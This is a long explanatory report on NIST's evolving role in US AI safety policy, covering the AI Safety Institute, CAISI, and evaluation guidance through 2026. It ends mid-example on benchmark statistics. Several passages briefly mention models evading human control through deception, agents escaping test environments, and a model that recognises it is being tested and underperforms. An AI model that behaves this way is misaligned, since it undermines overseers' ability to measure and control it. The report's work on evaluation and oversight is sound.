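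The finished plan called for "deeper, consistent, long-term engagement" in writing AI standards, according to *Final Plan to Prioritize Federal Agency Engagement*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. The plan also called for research on how to build trustworthiness into those standards. NIST lists four authors for the plan. The first, Elham Tabassi, was still central to this work four years later.

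Congress then put the job into law with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. *Federal AI Efforts Will Be Greatly Boosted by 2021 NDAA* explains that the act passed on January 1, 2021, as part of a defence bill that Trump had vetoed. Its section on NIST, now in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, requires the agency to advance "collaborative frameworks, standards, guidelines, and associated methods and techniques" for AI, and to support standards for trustworthy AI and for detecting bias. It also gave NIST two years to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI's risks.

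The law also covers safety, though mostly in its optional provisions. The director "may" support measurement research on safety and robustness, and on benchmarks for "safety assurance". The compulsory framework had to include common definitions of safety and eleven other aspects of trustworthiness, such as privacy and fairness. A 2022 amendment let the director set up testbeds to study what makes AI systems fail. Much of the Act's content repeated the 2019 assignment, but it added a permanent legal basis, a framework that NIST had to produce, and a budget on paper.

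NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 to complete an assignment from that law. In *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, testimony to a House hearing that October, Elham Tabassi (2023) described the framework as voluntary and usable in any sector, with guidelines for mapping, measuring and managing the characteristics of trustworthy AI. In *For Government Use of AI, What Gets Measured Gets Managed*, two Georgetown University researchers, Burtell and Toner (2024), argued that it left much unsettled. They counted eleven adjectives under "trustworthy" and compared the accompanying playbook to a water-safety website that links to different brands of test kits and purifiers, because the playbook doesn't establish which method to use when, or what result is acceptable.

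Still, the framework gave NIST a process it could reuse when chatbots became popular. In June 2023 the agency opened a working group to adapt the framework to generative AI, and about 1,000 people joined.

### The 2023 order and the institute

President Biden's order of October 30, 2023, changed the subject matter. The policy statement in the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) holds that safe AI requires "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations", which is close to how a metrologist would put it. Section 4.1 gave NIST 270 days, or until July 26, 2024, to do five main things:

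- write a companion to the risk framework for generative AI
- write a companion to its guidance on secure software, covering generative AI and powerful general models
- begin work on benchmarks and guidance that people could use to evaluate and audit what AI can do, especially where it could cause harm, such as in cybersecurity and biosecurity
- set guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for a system's flaws, so that developers could test their own models
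- help to make testing environments available, together with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation.

The first two were extensions of documents NIST already had, and the last built on the 2022 amendment. The focus on dangerous capabilities was new. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as, roughly, a very large general model that could make it much easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. NIST therefore had to help developers test for evasion of human control, a worry that planners had put under strategy 4 in 2016.

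NIST's guidance also acquired some legal force, though NIST gained no power to enforce it, much as with grocery scales. Section 4.2 required the secretary of commerce to make developers of these models report the results of red-team tests based on that guidance. The reporting requirement was based on the Defense Production Act and applied at first to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

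Section 4 contains the order's safety provisions but does not mention an AI Safety Institute. It assigns the tasks to the secretary of commerce, "acting through" NIST's director, and any office at NIST could have done them. The Department of Commerce (2023) announced the institute two days after the order. The announcement coincided with the AI Safety Summit in Britain, which Vice President Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo attended. According to the announcement, the institute would support the duties the order had given the department. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* later described the institute as established "at the direction of President Biden".

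Congress did not create the centre either. In 2024 a House committee approved a bill to add an AI centre to the 2020 Act, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science Space and Technology Committee*. In 2026 another bill to give the centre a basis in law was still moving through the House.

The announcement also went further than the order in one respect. In section 4.1, Biden had mainly asked NIST for guidance and tools to help others test models, but the institute's stated purpose included "evaluating the most advanced AI models" itself. Harris promised "rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models for public use", according to MeriTalk's *NIST to Launch AI Safety Institute*. Raimondo then appointed Elizabeth Kelly as director and Tabassi as chief technology officer. Tabassi had worked on most of the assignments that led up to the institute, helping to write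 the 2019 standards plan and leading NIST's programme on trustworthy AI.

### The reasons officials gave

Officials most often gave NIST's experience as the reason. Raimondo said the department would "build on NIST's long history of developing standards". Tabassi, testifying twelve days before the order, traced NIST's AI evaluations back to the fingerprint systems of the 1960s. Members of Congress had been saying similar things. At a House Science Committee hearing that June, the chairman, Frank Lucas, praised NIST's "precision measurement expertise" (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*).

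Officials also pointed to NIST's ties with industry, which they tended to present as a benefit of its having no regulatory power. Tabassi told the House that NIST, "as a non-regulatory agency", prided itself on its partnerships, and that its open way of working produced guidance that people trusted and therefore used. The implied argument is that companies will talk more freely to an agency that can't punish them. Raimondo's Department of Commerce quickly acted on this argument by setting up an AI safety consortium with more than 200 outside members, according to *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety*.

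At the institute's first workshop, on November 17, a speaker described the approach as combining "ambitious voluntary measures" with "sophisticated standards and evaluation capabilities", and said the consortium would help to build "a new measurement science for trustworthy AI" (NIST, 2023). The word "new" slightly weakens the argument from experience. If the science still had to be built, NIST's history suggested that its staff could build it, but didn't show that they already knew how to test a frontier model for danger.

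Officials said little about neutrality in their 2023 statements. The closest argument came from an outside witness, Caleb Watney, who co-leads a think tank called the Institute for Progress. In *Balancing Knowledge and Governance* (2023), his testimony to the same hearing as Tabassi's, he complained that AI companies pick the benchmarks that make their models look good. He wanted something like NIST's face recognition test, with a public leaderboard and agreed measures. But he was arguing for federal money for benchmarks, not for putting a safety institute at NIST. Brian Babin made the neutrality argument more fully in January 2026. His *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at AI Hearing* credited the Department of Commerce and NIST with "independent model evaluations that the private sector can trust". The centre had been running for two years by then, so this is better evidence of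 why it kept its supporters than of why it began.

Speed may have been a reason, but this is mostly an inference from the timing. Officials could announce the institute two days after the order because they used an existing agency with existing staff, under an existing law. None of the statements above gives speed as a reason, but using an existing agency must have been convenient.

Raimondo's own involvement in AI may also have been a reason. She ran the department that contains NIST, and the department's announcement credits her with helping to secure the safety commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023 and helping to shape a G7 code of conduct. A secretary that active on AI, heading to a summit where Britain was launching its own institute, would naturally want the American one in her department. This is a guess, but the official reasons come from press releases, speeches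 and testimony, which people write to persuade, and none of them records what the White House discussed.

The June hearing helps explain why few people objected to choosing NIST. Lucas, a Republican, wanted safeguards "without overregulation". Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, thought regulation might be necessary but said its outlines were still in dispute, and that Congress could meanwhile invest in research and people. A measurement agency suited both, because giving it work didn't commit anyone to regulating or not regulating.

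Even so, not everyone who wanted safety tests assumed that NIST should run them. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, gave the committee five recommendations. One was to test large models before their release. A separate one was to give NIST enough resources to continue its risk framework and take part in international standards. He also suggested that companies report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. Biden's order used the same figure four months later, so Matheny's testimony seems to have been close to the White House's thinking.

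### The other candidates

The Department of Energy was the most obvious alternative to NIST within the government, and it was also given evaluation work. In the same part of the order, the Biden administration gave it 270 days to plan its own evaluation tools and testbeds. These had to cover, at a minimum, nuclear, biological and chemical threats, nonproliferation, critical infrastructure and energy security, and the department also had to develop guardrails against those risks. On paper, that is closer to testing for dangerous abilities than most of NIST's list. The Department of Homeland Security was told to study how people might misuse AI to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and it got a new advisory board with "Safety and Security" in its name.

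It is unclear why the institute then went to Commerce rather than Energy. Lack of expertise at Energy can't have been the reason, since Babin says its laboratories and science office have some of the country's leading AI experts. Perhaps officials saw Energy as the place for work on weapons threats, much of it secret, and wanted the institute to work openly with companies and universities. The consortium fits that explanation, but no official seems to have given it publicly.

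A licensing regulator would have been a much bigger change. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he favoured a new agency to license the most capable models. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system under an independent oversight body. Congress enacted neither idea. A president can't set up a general licensing system without a law that allows it, and even the order's reporting rule had to rely on the Defense Production Act for its authority. The White House did leave the question open by telling Homeland Security to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing" models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction. The public record doesn't show whether anyone there seriously considered a new agency in 2023, but the need for legislation is probably enough to explain why the White House didn't create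 one.

Choosing NIST did not rule out a regulator either. Burtell and Toner use drinking water to show what regulation by measurement involves. The Environmental Protection Agency has a list of contaminants and, for each one, a detection method and a concentration it considers acceptable. For AI, the government had given NIST the work on methods, but had not decided what level of danger would be unacceptable or who would act on a bad result.

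The remaining option was a federally funded research and development centre, a laboratory that an outside organisation runs for a government agency, as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. The main attraction of such a centre is pay, because it can compete for AI researchers more easily than NIST can. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* reports that new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most federal employees, and that senior researchers earn at least five times the cap.

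That proposal dates from after July 2025, so it can't show what officials considered in 2023, but it does show how long the option would have taken. Recent centres took about 18 months to set up. NIST's cybersecurity centre took 17, from a first notice in April 2013 to a contract in September 2014. If Raimondo had announced an AI centre of this type on November 1, 2023, it would have opened in about May 2025 at that pace. By then, President Trump had already revoked Biden's order, which NIST's list of mandates dates to January 20, 2025.

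### A large assignment and a small budget

Burtell and Toner pointed out in March 2024 that neither the order nor the institute came with new money. Senate appropriators had proposed $10 million for the institute, but the two researchers said this funding was not yet secured and was a "meager beginning" in any case.

| What the money was for | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Safety Institute | $10 million | Proposed by Senate appropriators |
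| All of NIST's AI work under the 2020 Act, fiscal year 2024 | $85.18 million | Authorised |
| The UK's AI Safety Institute | £100 million a year, about $125 million | Promised, according to Burtell and Toner |
| The Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded centre with about 700 staff | About $130 million a year | Annual budget, according to the Federation of American Scientists |

Congress authorised about $391 million for NIST's AI work from 2021 to 2025. Authorisation permits spending up to that amount, but an agency can't spend the money until Congress appropriates it in a separate law. The figure shows what legislators thought the job might need, but it doesn't show how much NIST received.

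NIST couldn't easily make up the difference from its other funds. Its whole budget was around $1 billion to $1.3 billion a year, and from fiscal 2022 on it had received less than it asked for, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency’s AI Mandate*. Burtell and Toner cite a National Academies study that found leaks and power outages in NIST's buildings. Then Congress cut the agency's budget for 2024. In May, about two months before the deadline for the order's main tasks, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told a House hearing that the agency had frozen hiring, taken on fewer students and postdocs, and cut back some programmes (American Institute of Physics [AIP], 2024).

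The Federation of American Scientists estimates that a serious evaluation effort needs millions of dollars a year in computing. With $10 million, the institute could afford roughly 28 people if it spent $3 million on computing and each employee cost $250,000 a year including overheads. They would have had to develop guidelines, run a consortium of more than 200 members, work with foreign institutes and test the most advanced models in the world.

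A budget like that favours work that outside experts will do for free. They will comment on draft guidance and join working groups without pay, as the thousand members of the generative AI group did, but testing a frontier model takes computing power and specialists whom AI companies also want to hire. The institute's early output may therefore partly reflect what NIST could afford, rather than what measurement scientists think is important.

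As a remedy, the federation suggested a charitable foundation that could raise private money for NIST, as one does for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In November 2023, ten philanthropies had pledged $200 million for work on AI's harms and responsible use, twenty times the institute's proposed budget. The risk is that donors will want something in return. Critics have faulted the CDC's foundation for taking Coca-Cola's money for research on obesity and diet. To limit this risk, the federation proposed disclosure rules and a ban on donors' involvement in managing projects. Even with those rules, a gift from a company that NIST tests would be awkward, because companies are supposed to trust the agency as a neutral tester.

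The pay problem has continued since the institute was renamed. In 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House Science Committee that the government needed an organisation that could recruit talented people for "tours of duty" in testing and evaluation, and that this "does require resources", according to FedScoop.

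## How have people argued over NIST's proper role in AI safety?

The AI Safety Institute had too little money and too few staff to do all its work in-house, and an early public dispute was over which outsiders NIST would pay. Later disputes were about whom it should hire, whether it should test AI models at all, and who should give it orders. People on every side appealed to NIST's tradition of measurement.

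### The House letter of December 2023

On December 14, 2023, six weeks after the institute's launch, six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. The committee's senior Republican and Democrat, Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren, led the letter. The members praised NIST and asked it for metrics and test methods, the kind of work it had always done, but they criticized the research it might build on. According to Nextgov/FCW's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding*, they wrote that findings in the field were often "self-referential" and lacked the quality that comes from expert criticism, and that researchers disagreed about the field's scope, categories and definitions.

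The members also criticized evaluation methods for poor construct validity. A metrologist would make much the same complaint, since people must agree on what a quantity is before anyone can measure it.

The members raised this because the institute could give grants to outside groups, and they didn't want to pay for weak research or for work that companies kept secret. VentureBeat connected their concern to a possible grant to RAND, the research organisation whose head had testified to the same committee that June. NIST had not announced a competition for its planned grants, and the members asked for a briefing on how the process would work.

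Ten weeks after the letter, three of its six signatories, Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte, joined a request to House appropriators for money for the institute, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). They seem to have wanted an institute that met NIST's usual standards, and to have been unsure that the AI safety field could meet them, though the letter can look like an attack on the institute.

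Within two months, the research group Data & Society cited the letter, which had demanded rigour in grant-making, as evidence that AI safety methods lacked scientific validity. Its *Response to RFI Related to NIST’s Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) concluded that NIST should build agreement on methods that were both "empirically sound" and "rights-protecting".

### The dispute over Paul Christiano

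In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over the expected hiring of Paul Christiano for a senior post at the institute. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He also had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. Many of its members worry that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Staff reportedly feared that these ties would compromise the institute's "objectivity and integrity". They were also reportedly angry that the appointment had come directly from Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, through a rushed process.

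The evidence for a staff revolt is thin. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge of the situation". It did not identify them as NIST employees or say how many people had threatened to leave.

The reported objection still deserves an answer. NIST usually guards against a biased tester by withholding the test data, fixing the scoring rules in advance and publishing the method. These procedures work fairly well whatever the tester believes, but they require a settled test. In early 2024 there was hardly any settled test for dangerous abilities in general models, so a lot depended on the judgement of whoever designed the first tests. An employee who thought catastrophe unlikely would also have brought a bias to that job.

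Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended the choice of Christiano, arguing that President Biden had already set the institute's tasks. These included work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for which Kaushik called Christiano "extremely qualified". Christiano's background was in AI, not weapons, so he was probably better suited to another of Biden's concerns, models that evade human control. Kaushik also pointed out that the deadlines in Biden's order required NIST to hire quickly.

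But Kaushik also sympathised with the scientists. He said NIST had always done "methodical measurement research that is highly grounded", and that testing for "hypothetical risks from general purpose models" was uncharted territory. He hoped the institute would build on the agency's strengths instead of remaking its mission. Emily Bender, a University of Washington professor and critic of effective altruism, blamed the order itself, which would mean that hiring someone else would have changed little. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST’s Integrity* (McBride, 2024) quotes her complaint that NIST "has been directed to worry about these fantasy scenarios".

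Christiano became the institute's head of AI safety. When McBride retold the episode that August, he mentioned the threats to resign but no resignations.

### Should a measurement agency test models?

Keegan McBride, a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, saw the dispute as an early sign of a larger problem. He argued that NIST owes its influence to its neutrality, and that it stays neutral by concentrating on measurement science. If NIST judged particular AI systems, people with a stake in the results would have a reason to lobby over them. The damage could then spread to the rest of NIST's work, because companies and foreign governments adopt its standards partly out of trust. McBride wanted NIST to develop methods and tools for evaluating AI, and thought NIST was probably a good home for the institute, but he opposed NIST running the evaluations itself.

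The AD-X2 affair is a good precedent for this fear, since in 1953 a commerce secretary who disliked the bureau's test results tried to remove its director. But NIST also spent years testing commercial face recognition products and publishing findings that some vendors must have disliked, and its reputation improved, which is a good precedent for the other side. Still, a finding that a chatbot could help someone make a weapon would be easier to dispute than a face recognition error rate, and it could cost the developer far more.

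The policy writer Dean Ball made the opposite case in early 2025, in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*. The new Trump administration had just suggested that agencies consider firing "probationary" employees, a category that covers recent hires. Nearly everyone at the institute was a recent hire, so the suggestion could have closed it. (The administration later clarified that it was not ordering such firings.)

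Ball thought the government plainly needed to know what determined attackers could do with frontier models. He quoted OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. He argued that anyone who called such risks science fiction had to explain why the companies were wrong or lying about their own products. The institute already had technical talent and testing agreements with leading developers, and it had no regulatory power to abuse. Closing it would mean rebuilding the same capacity elsewhere.

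Ball's longer-term argument relied more on measurement. He described a hospital that wants to buy an AI system for updating health records. The state regulator tells the hospital to do a good job and write a report about it, but neither knows what a good job is. Ball called this a problem of measurement and evaluation, "the precise specialties of AISI and NIST". He thought the institute could publish guidelines and free software to help others write their own tests, but he didn't expect it to write one for every industry.

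McBride worried that a politicised institute would damage a neutral NIST. Ball, however, thought NIST was the more political of the two, because its risk framework dealt with bias and misinformation, while the institute had published nothing he would call "woke".

NIST probably has to test AI models to learn how to test them well. Many of the flaws in its early speech tests became apparent only after teams had run their systems, which suggests that no one can develop a good test without trying it on real systems. This narrows the disagreement over NIST's role, because it can test models without deciding which ones are too dangerous to release, just as it doesn't fine grocers for inaccurate scales.

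### "Back to basics"

The Department of Commerce dropped "safety" from the institute's name in June 2025, renaming it CAISI. At a Consumer Technology Association event a month later, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused the Biden administration of having "hijacked" NIST and "turned it into a safety model evaluation agency", according to MeriTalk. He said NIST should go "back to basics", by which he meant setting excellent standards and doing "critical metrology or measurement science around AI models".

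Kratsios wanted NIST to stay involved in evaluations by defining them. He asked, "What does a good eval look like?" and said people needed a shared language before they could answer. Each industry would then choose its own measures. Banks, for example, would work out what an AI system for finance has to do, using methods NIST had shown to be sound.

This programme is quite sensible for a measurement laboratory, and it is close to McBride's, but the history behind it is less convincing. NIST had been evaluating AI systems since the late 1960s, so testing was as much one of its "basics" as writing standards. In 2023 the subject of that testing changed from how accurate a system is to how dangerous it might be.

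The administration's documents were also friendlier to testing than Kratsios's remarks. When the Department of Commerce renamed the centre, it still assigned the centre to lead unclassified evaluations of risky capabilities. The White House's AI Action Plan, published on July 23, 2025, gave NIST both jobs. It listed NIST first among the science agencies that were to lead work on measuring and evaluating AI models. NIST and its centre were to publish guidance for other agencies' own evaluations, and the centre was to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to share what they had learned. The plan separately put the centre in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, together with the models' developers and agencies with expertise in weapons and cyberattacks. Ball, who had by then joined Kratsios's office, was the plan's main staff author.

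The plan also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework. McBride expected political pressure to follow from testing particular models, but here the White House was ordering changes to a voluntary guidance document, the type of work he considered safe for NIST.

By 2026 Kratsios was telling Congress that the government needed money to recruit people for testing and evaluation. The administration had accepted that someone in government should test frontier models, but it was less clear that NIST would be in charge.

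### Who directs federal testing in 2026?

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a process for testing how well AI models can hack. The order's text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes roughly these steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, part of Homeland Security) develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a threshold score.
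2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building crosses the threshold. The NSA's director decides, and a model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to that model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

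Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out using this process to create a licensing requirement. The three lead agencies must consult NIST, among other bodies, when designing the process, but NIST isn't named as an adviser on the NSA director's decisions about particular models. The consulting role came late. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, found that officials added the secretary of commerce to the consultation chain between a rejected May draft and the signed order. They also cut the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30, while some in industry had wanted 14.

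Another participant, the National Cyber Director, runs a White House office for cybersecurity policy. The director is also formally only an adviser, but the office has been handling public requests for the framework's documents. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported on August 3 that the administration had settled the details, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The White House official who confirmed this didn't say which metrics the government would use or how it would report results. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. That month the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for the records, but the cyber director's office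 later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The White House also announced a voluntary accord with industry on September 29, when the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Two days later Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, also warned against overregulation (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*).

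Since then, authority has become concentrated in Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In October Trump put him in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton is also the president's "AI czar". Cairncross then left, and Clayton became acting National Cyber Director as well. *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) quotes a former official who thinks this could concentrate more authority in the White House. A senior administration official told Sabin that Clayton would hold the post only until the Senate confirms a successor.

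NIST's centre, now called CAISI, has had much less stable leadership. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*), and NIST's head has been filling in. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press in the report ABC News carried that centre officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others hope being close to the president will bring the centre influence and money.

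The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how particular models perform. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the administration had ordered the halt. By August, members of Congress were asking why. McBride had warned that testing would expose NIST to politics, and this looks like an example, though the pressure came from the government itself rather than from companies lobbying over their results.

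NIST still has a substantial part in federal testing, most of it outside the classified process:

| Task | Who is responsible | NIST's part |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the classified hacking benchmark and its threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Adviser |
| Deciding whether a model crosses the threshold | The NSA's director | None specified |
| Designing the voluntary framework with developers | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Adviser |
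| Unclassified evaluations of risky capabilities | CAISSI | Leads, but no longer publishes reports on models |
| Guidance on how to evaluate models | CAISSI | Leads, and asks for public comment |
| Grading AI systems in selected areas | NIST's AI Technology Evaluation | Leads |

In the last programme, which is new, NIST uses exclusive data to grade models (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). This closely resembles its older tests. NIST also continues to issue guidance, including the November draft on uplift that it opened for comment. *Super intelligence* (2017), a NIST web page that staff updated in September 2026, still lists testing and evaluation among the agency's main AI activities.

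In 2025, Kratsios wanted NIST to work out what a good evaluation looks like and leave the rest to others. The 2026 order departs somewhat from that division of labour, because the security agencies develop the benchmark as well as using it and so have taken over some of the measurement science. The benchmark covers only hacking. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, towards security. It adds that the framework will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

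The case for secrecy is reasonable. A published hacking test could teach attackers. Developers could also train their models to pass it, which is why NIST has always kept its test data from the teams it evaluates. But NIST published its methods and results, so outsiders could look for mistakes. With a classified benchmark, an unpublished framework and no public reports, outsiders can check very little.

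Several critics want to restore some of that checking, and most of them would give NIST or its centre a larger role. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the NSA's assessments and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, which the order lacks. An extra check takes time and money, but these research centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), Jake Taylor, who set up CAISI, asks for safety benchmarks that are "public and interpretable".

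Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, went further in October. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they want CAISSI to lead the writing of "technically grounded and measurable standards", including ones for keeping AI agents from escaping test environments. They also want the centre, the Department of Energy and the national laboratories to become federal testing sites, and want universities and other qualified outsiders to be allowed to test models. The senators sent their letter to Clayton and Kratsios, which suggests they think those two officials' offices make the decisions.

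Johnson calls CAISI the administration's main body for testing models, but AI companies and auditors they have chosen still do almost all the testing. Chris Painter, president of one such auditor, METR, told Congress that OpenAI had invited METR to investigate a hacking incident and that nondisclosure agreements limited what its researchers could discuss. Companies usually set the terms for testing frontier models, whereas those that wanted a score in NIST's face recognition tests had to accept NIST's terms.

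## How does the measurement tradition shape what the US centre works on?

The US centre depends on AI companies for access to unreleased models, but it has more say over which measurement problems its staff study and what advice they publish. It has set out priorities for that work twice, as the AI Safety Institute in May 2024 and as CAISI after the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The centre was part of NIST both times, so the host agency alone can't explain the differences between the two agendas.

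### Two agendas from one agency

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's 2024 strategic vision had two principles: beneficial AI depends on AI safety, and AI safety depends on science. According to NIST's announcement, the institute wanted to address a lack of standard metrics for frontier models, immature testing methods and weak coordination on safety. It planned to test advanced models and do technical research, but also to write guidance on reducing risks. The institute promised "risk-based mitigation guidelines and safety mechanisms" on its *Guidelines* web page (2024), which staff last updated three days before President Biden left office. The one document on the page was a draft on how developers should manage the risk of deliberate misuse of their models.

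In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman set out CAISI's later agenda as 21 open questions in three parts. They begin by complaining that many evaluators don't state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid.

More than half of the questions are about validity. For example, researchers often claim that a model is good at mathematical reasoning when they have only measured how accurately it answers maths problems. Keller and colleagues want to know how evaluators can close that gap, how well tests before release predict what happens afterwards, and how much a score depends on the wording of the prompt. They also want to distinguish a model's worst behaviour from its average, which matters a lot for safety because a rare failure can do most of the harm.

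The second part covers how to interpret results. Some benchmark reports have no error bars, and many have no human baseline, so a reader can't tell whether a score of 70% is better or worse than a doctor's. Keller and colleagues ask how evaluators should state uncertainty, choose baselines, compare models and combine conflicting results, and what they should be required to report.

The third part covers measurement in the field, including how AI changes real outcomes over time, whether it can help people do realistic biological laboratory work, and how to involve users and the public in assessments.

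None of the 21 questions is about how to make a model safer, and the word "safety" doesn't appear in the piece. The closest is about how to measure "the causal effect of safeguards and other interventions". An answer would help a developer find out which of two safeguards works better, but someone else would have to invent the safeguards. NIST had the same role in speech recognition, where it scored systems that other people built.

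Keller and colleagues show the same preference for measurement in asking when a model's written reasoning and its hidden activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text, allow more reliable measurements than its answers alone. Many safety researchers study activations to detect deception or change how a model behaves, but CAISI is interested here in using them for measurement. That could still be very useful for safety. If a model fails a test of hacking ability and its reasoning mentions that it is probably being tested, the tester has a reason to distrust the low score.

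Guidance on mitigating risk and the idea that good AI depends on safety were prominent in 2024 but are missing from the later list. That list adds much more detail about validity and uncertainty, and it newly includes measuring how much AI raises productivity. Both agendas include better tests, but the stated purpose of those tests changed from safety in 2024 to innovation and adoption in Keller and colleagues' agenda.

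This comparison probably exaggerates the change. The first document is an institutional strategy, while the second is a blog post that describes its selection as initial and incomplete. The centre also still works on reducing some risks, mostly as part of its security work. In NIST (2026), a March briefing for the agency's advisory committee, staff listed forthcoming guidelines on securing AI agents and on "anti-distillation", or stopping rivals from training their own models on a model's output. In October the centre published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation, according to NIST's news page. These measures protect systems and laboratories more than they change what a model tends to do.

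### From principles to procedures

NIST's tradition affects other testers mostly through its guidance, where staff turn ideas such as validity and uncertainty into steps that an evaluator can follow. In January 2026 CAISI released a draft called AI 800-2 on automated benchmarks, which are tests that a computer runs and scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft has three main sections, in the order an evaluator would need them:

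1. Define the objective of the evaluation and select benchmarks that suit it.
2. Implement the evaluation and run it.
3. Analyse the results and report them.

This is close to how NIST handles a weight, where the technician first has to know which quantity is being measured. Many AI evaluators start with a popular benchmark and work out afterwards what the score means. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective, and recommends them particularly for organisations that are short of time, expertise or resources.

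Comments on the draft closed on March 31. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that evaluators should treat reliability as an objective alongside accuracy. An agent that completes each task on eight tries out of ten behaves differently from one that always completes the same eight tasks out of ten, though both score 80%.

The draft has already had some influence abroad. The international network of AI institutes, NAAIMES (2026), published its own best practices in July and referred readers to AI 800-2 for problems specific to agents, such as how to configure the closed environment in which an agent runs. The network's document leaves out the interpretation of results and attempts to break a model's safeguards. Both are important for judging danger and harder to standardise than running a benchmark.

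A companion report, AI 800-3, covers statistics. *New Report*, NIST's February 2026 announcement of it, distinguishes two meanings of a score. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions.

Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions and a model gets the same 164 right every time. Its benchmark accuracy is 82%, with no uncertainty. But if the questions are a random sample from a larger set, its generalized accuracy has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, because a different 200 questions would have given a different score. Running the model again on the same questions would not reduce this error. When an evaluator reports "82%", readers need to know which accuracy it refers to.

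The report also recommends the generalized linear mixed model, a technique that is common in other fields but rare in AI testing. It estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question, and treats the questions as a sample from a larger population. NIST tried it on 22 language models and three benchmarks. It usually gave narrower error bars than simple averaging, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

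It also revealed differences that an average hides. The models scored about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems, a model tended to do equally well each time it saw the same question, but some questions were much harder than others. The logic questions were more alike in difficulty, and the models were less consistent on each one. In a set of graduate-level science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings barely predicted which questions were hard for the models. That suggests that either different things are hard for models than for people, or the ratings were wrong.

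### Two models and 200 questions

These statistical choices can decide whether a tester may claim that one model is better than another. Suppose the first model scores 82% and the second 78% on the same 200 questions, with these results:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 148 | 16 |
| First model wrong | 8 | 28 |

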